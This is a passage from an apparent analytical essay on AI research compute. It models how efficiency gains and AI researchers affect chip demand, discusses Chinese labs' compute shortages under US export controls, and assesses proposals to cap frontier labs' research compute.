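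(1−s)·(η − σ)

so demand for chips rises when η is greater than σ.

The next table compares the two effects for a laboratory with σ = 0.5 that spends equally on labor and compute. A fixed research budget corresponds to η = 1.

| What becomes 1% more productive | Change in demand for chips, η = 1 | Change in demand for chips, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | −0.25% | +0.25% |
| Researchers | +0.25% | +0.75% |
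| Both | 0 | +1% |

With a fixed budget, this laboratory needs fewer chips when its methods save compute and more when its researchers become more productive. If both improve by 1%, σ cancels out and demand for chips changes by η − 1 percent. Whether automation raises that demand then depends only on how much more research the laboratory buys when progress gets cheaper.

Tadepalli's result also depends on a growing budget. In Greenblatt's model σ is 1, so a laboratory with a fixed budget (η = 1) would buy no extra chips when AI makes its researchers more productive. Anthropic's budget did grow, but rising revenue and easier financing would have expanded it anyway.

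In practice the two effects occur together, because AI agents both run experiments and look for methods that need less compute. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, if a laboratory's researchers become four times as productive, its demand for research compute quadruples. If its methods also become twice as efficient and experiments stay at the same capability, demand rises by a further factor of about 1.76, to about seven times the original amount. With full absorption, demand rises only fourfold. Demand for chips rises steeply in both cases, so an increase at a partly automated laboratory is weak evidence about absorption.

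More productive researchers can also make a Jevons effect more likely, as in the earlier example with ten times the labor.

### AI researchers need chips too

In 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked people to imagine AI researchers running on separate chips from those used for experiments. A real laboratory has to divide its chips' time between running agents and training test models, so AI labor leaves less compute for experiments. Tadepalli's calculation assumes that the rise in researchers' productivity takes no compute away from experiments.

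To see how large this cost could become, suppose AI does all the research and a laboratory divides a fixed stock of research chips between agents and experiments. If a fraction f goes to agents and labor grows in proportion to the chips that run it, Greenblatt's formula makes the pace of research proportional to

f^0.55 × (1−f)^0.45

This is highest when f is 0.55. The laboratory would then use 55% of its research chips to run AI researchers, leaving 45% for experiments.

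The best share is smaller if agents duplicate each other's work. Greenblatt stresses that adding people helps much less than having the same people work faster. If doubling the number of agents helped only as much as making them 1.4 times as fast, the exponent on f would halve, and the best share would be about 38%.

AI-led research at Anthropic was far below either level, taking about 12% of the company's research compute in one July week, according to an estimate Anthropic released in September 2026. Even if all of this had gone to running agents, moving it to experiments would have increased the compute for experiments by only about 14%. By Greenblatt's formula, that increase would have sped up research by about 6%, before subtracting the work the agents would no longer do.

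The 12% doesn't measure how strongly agents and experiments competed for compute, because an AI-led project uses chips both to run the agents and to train the models they test. Agents might have used one percentage point and their experiments eleven, in which case running AI researchers took little compute, or the reverse, in which case the agents used most of the compute in AI-led projects. The figure also may not include agents used by human researchers who lead their own projects. It covers a single week in July, so it can't be used to tell how the share has changed since then.

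A method that reduces the compute each agent needs may or may not ease this competition. If each agent needs half as many chips, a fully automated laboratory following Greenblatt's formula still gives 55% of its chips to agents. It runs twice as many agents and the same number of experiments as before, so the rebound in compute used for AI labor is 100%. If labor and compute are instead complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, the best share for agents falls from 50% to about 41%, and the laboratory can run about 17% more experiments with the same chips.

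## What happens when research compute cannot grow

A laboratory that can't get more chips can't respond to an efficiency gain by using more compute in total, which rules out a Jevons effect. But it can still use up the saved compute by running larger experiments. Chinese developers have been fairly close to this position since 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Some researchers now propose limiting American laboratories' research compute to slow AI progress.

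### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

In mid-2026 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that the company's biggest disadvantage was a lack of computing power, according to meeting minutes that Zhang describes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, according to the minutes, and most of them had arrived in the previous two months. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the minutes are genuine, and Liang was raising money, which gave him a reason to blame a problem that more funding could solve.

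Using all 20,000 of its chips, DeepSeek could repeat V3's final training run, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, in roughly six days, or some 60 times a year. Liang said the largest AI models now use about 800 billion parameters for each word fragment, compared with 37 billion for V3. By the usual rule of thumb, training such a model on 16 trillion fragments would take about 72 million chip-hours, or five months on the same chips. DeepSeek can therefore run many experiments at the scale of its old models but hardly any at the scale of the largest new ones.

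Liang also said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model that large even with all the money from its latest funding round, about $7.4 billion. Renting chips for the run above would cost about $144 million, so he must have had a larger cost in mind. Training on six times as much text would raise that to about $900 million. If experiments and other development cost nine times as much as the run, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the total would be about $9 billion.

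DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to get more out of limited compute, according to Trivium China (2026). By DeepSeek's own figures, reported in Zafar's *DeepSeek Aims At Memory Shortage With Latest AI Model*, V4 needs 27% of its predecessor's computation to produce each word fragment and 10% of the memory for storing earlier text. The memory saving lets the model work with longer texts. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese developers have also used their efficiency to cut prices substantially. Both changes help customers but don't let researchers run more experiments.

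The savings didn't end DeepSeek's compute shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in the chip newsletter *Weekly*, judged that DeepSeek lacked the compute to offer V4 at scale. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that the company also put off training a model that could generate other media besides text, mainly because it lacked compute and cash, and that it sought outside investors partly to train larger models. DeepSeek's wish for larger models is consistent with absorption, but it doesn't show how much of the savings went into larger experiments.

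Much richer companies report the same problem. Eastmoney's *算力告急！腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招* (2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 nearly equaled its total for the previous three years, yet the company plans to cut some loss-making businesses to free up money for chips. Tencent must therefore place a high value on additional compute. Its president said the shortage could delay the next generation of its Hunyuan model, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

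### How laboratories with fewer chips keep up

Chinese laboratories have stayed closer to the frontier than their budgets would suggest. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether better methods could make up for this gap, and points out that a method helps a laboratory catch up only if its richer rivals gain less from it. If a laboratory and its rival both become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in their effective compute remains tenfold.

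Epoch AI doubts that poorer laboratories discover new methods faster, because richer ones can test more ideas, pay more for talent and gain more from methods, such as the transformer, whose value grows with scale. Scarce compute might still push researchers to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it.

Copying a method takes less compute than discovering it. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. They still had to work out the details, and MiniMax and Z.ai continue to spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Rich laboratories can also copy methods that poorer ones publish.

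Epoch AI finds distillation, which means training on a rival model's answers, the most convincing explanation, because it transfers some of the rival's abilities without repeating the research behind them. Distillation can take as few as 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude.

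The benefits of distillation vary by task. DeepSeek's R1 scores 97% on a mathematics test and 72% on a hard science test. A model with 1.5 billion parameters distilled from R1 scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

DeepSeek's own figures are roughly compatible with this. According to the minutes, it gets results comparable to those of leading American companies with a twentieth of their computing power, but 12 to 18 months later. If the computation needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, the delay accounts for a factor of three to five. That leaves a factor of about four to seven to be explained by distillation, DeepSeek's own methods and the extra chips that American companies may use to serve more customers.

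### Why the test isn't clean

A clean experiment would hold a laboratory's chip supply constant while its methods improved, and count the experiments it ran. Chinese laboratories don't meet this condition because their chip supplies have changed. DeepSeek had just received most of its chips, and the American government alleges that it also trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia processors. Kok and colleagues' article includes one analyst's estimate that Chinese companies rent about 30% of their AI compute from data centers abroad.

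These laboratories also learn from near-frontier experiments that richer rivals pay for. When OpenAI shows that a method works on a very large model, a follower can adopt it without a confirmation run of its own. The follower's absorption share, β, may look low only because another company has done the large experiments. If the leaders stopped running these experiments, the follower might have to run them itself.

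Changing chips complicates the comparison further, because a delay caused by unfamiliar hardware could look like one caused by a shortage of experiments. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while it was adapting to different chips. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang still told investors that training on domestic chips was a priority, and that he expected Huawei to start delivering them as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

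A growing gap in capability doesn't show absorption either. R1 came out within months of o1, but by July 2026 Liang put DeepSeek's lag at more than a year. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, gives a range of 6 to 18 months for Chinese AI as a whole. Even with full relief, DeepSeek could fall behind rivals that had the same methods and bought chips faster. The evidence that efficiency hasn't made up for missing chips in a race is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular value of β.

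New American rules may provide a better test. Since November 19, 2026, data centers outside the United States have needed a license to supply Chinese customers with large amounts of computing power. Suppose a developer loses 30% of its research compute and methods keep improving threefold a year. With full relief, it would return to its old number of experiments in about four months, while with full absorption it would run 30% fewer until it found more chips. Tencent gave its warning two days after the American government announced the rules, which was too early for it to show which will happen.

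### A proposal to cap research compute

In Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, propose that laboratories publish how they use their compute and then shift much of it away from making models more capable. The proposal has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the person responsible, and the code or model involved.
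2. It separates capabilities work from everything else.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects that it has classed as other work.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Capabilities compute includes compute used for experiments, final training runs, generating training data and running AI agents that help with any of this work. It also includes compute used for projects that improve both safety and capabilities.

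In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of a hypothetical company's compute that goes to capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, such as safety, rises from 4% to 11%. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year.

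Cutting a laboratory's research compute by 70% would probably slow its research by less than 70%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a baseline in which the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute. Under that formula, cutting the research share of compute from 64% to 19% reduces the pace by about 46%. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) suggests a similar relationship, in which 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. Both figures are assumptions about the average effect of compute, and we can't infer from either how long a cap would keep working as methods improve.

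### What a cap would do at each value of β

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed total stock of chips and runs 100 informative experiments a month. A cap then cuts its compute for experiments in the same proportion as in Dean and Larsen's example, leaving enough for about 30 a month. After that, methods become three times as efficient each year.

| Absorption share (β) | Experiments at the start of the cap | After one year | After two years | Time until the laboratory is back to 100 |
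|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full relief) | 30 | 89 | 267 | 1.1 years |
| 0.5 | 30 | 51 | 89 | 2.2 years |
| 0.9 | 30 | 33 | 37 | 11 years |
| 1 (full absorption) | 30 | 30 | 30 | never |

With full relief, better methods undo the initial cut in little more than a year, but with full absorption they add no experiments, because each experiment has to grow as fast as methods improve. The cap still slows research in the first row, where the laboratory runs 89 experiments after a year instead of the 300 it would run without the cap. But a government that wants to keep research below a certain pace could not rely on a fixed cap for long.

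To hold the laboratory at 30 experiments under full relief, regulators would have to lower the cap from 19% to about 6% after one year and 2% after two. With β at 0.5, they would have to lower it to 11% and then 6%. Such low caps would be difficult to enforce. Dean and Larsen think that stronger audits could limit errors to about 6% when companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the possible error would be as large as a 6% cap.

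The table leaves out the slowdown that a cap would probably cause in the search for better methods. If efficiency gains slow with the square root of the number of experiments, the laboratory needs 1.5 years instead of 1.1 to recover under full relief, and 3 years instead of 2.2 when β is 0.5. This calculation extends Gan's square-root formula to experiments.

Dean and Larsen would cap research compute as a percentage of a company's total compute. If the company's stock of chips tripled every year, 19% of the stock would exceed 64% of the original stock after about 1.1 years, even without better methods. A percentage cap therefore holds research compute constant only if the company's total compute stops growing.

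A laboratory could also respond by training a smaller frontier model. If experiments must be a fixed fraction of the frontier run's size to be informative, a frontier run 70% smaller allows experiments 70% smaller, and the laboratory can run as many as before. It would give up the capability of the larger run, worth roughly a year of efficiency gains, but could keep improving its methods at the old rate. Competition would normally discourage this, but a cap on every major laboratory would reduce the pressure. In that case, even a strict requirement for experiments to be near frontier scale would cause a one-time setback more than a lasting slowdown.

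Confirmation runs could make a cap on compute more restrictive over time, because they don't need less compute as methods improve. In the earlier invented example, 100 units of compute were at first enough for two improvements. With 30 units, the laboratory would need methods eight times as efficient to make two again, and it could never make more than three, because confirming each one takes 10 units.

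A cap would not by itself prevent runaway progress. Whether progress runs away on a fixed stock of chips depends on β and the returns to research effort, not on the size of the stock. A smaller stock would delay the acceleration. Larsen and Dean expect only this delay, and they want governments to use the extra year to put a more durable policy in place.

### Would thriftier methods get round a cap?

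People who expect caps on research compute to work think researchers can't find better methods without experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds this assumption into a model of how long a task AI can complete. In the model, compute for experiments drives progress in algorithms, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the task length. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable and that it rules out runaway progress from software alone. The model therefore can't settle whether software progress could continue without more chips.

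Tadepalli's argument for limits on research compute gives reason to expect a large immediate effect, because in his formula a cut in compute slows research however good the researchers are. But the formula measures compute in chips, so it can't show how many experiments those chips will support two years later.

On the other side, Fortune quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that researchers who are short of compute "come up with extremely smart algorithms". Huang had an interest in arguing that restrictions backfire, because Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China. Better evidence comes from Peter Barnett, who found that about half of the methods behind two leading models needed little compute to develop. A cap would do little to stop researchers from developing such methods, and they might look harder for them if they had fewer chips.

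Even a complete ban on training wouldn't stop companies from finding ways to save compute. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considered requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, and noted that people would still find ways to run existing models with less compute. Companies would have a strong reason to do so, since using less compute per answer raises profits. Once the ban ended, the same methods would let a laboratory run more AI researchers on its chips.

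However, methods developed at small scale may not be enough. The largest known gains grew with scale, and some methods need large runs before anyone can tell that they work. DeepSeek had talented researchers, published methods to copy and stronger models to learn from, and still reported falling behind for lack of chips. American laboratories under a shared cap would have no uncapped leader to learn from, which should make the cap more effective. The cap would probably slow Chinese developers too, as the AI Futures Project argues, because they would have weaker American models to distill.

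The two sides also disagree about what happens when a cap ends. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that delaying only training runs would create a "software overhang", a store of better methods that laboratories have found but not yet used. Capping research compute should reduce this overhang, because it also slows the search for methods. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a cap leaves its own overhang, since a company can move its chips back to research once the cap ends. In the full-relief row of the table, lifting the cap after a year would raise the number of experiments from 89 to 300 almost at once.

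Regulators could limit AI labor as well as compute. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) considers allowing laboratories to use only models at least several months old for AI research. Because elifland and romeo expect a compute cap to slow progress immediately and a delay on new models to have more lasting benefits, they would ideally combine the two. The case for doing so is strongest if β is low, because a cap alone would then quickly become less effective, and older, weaker models would take longer to find the methods that undermine it.
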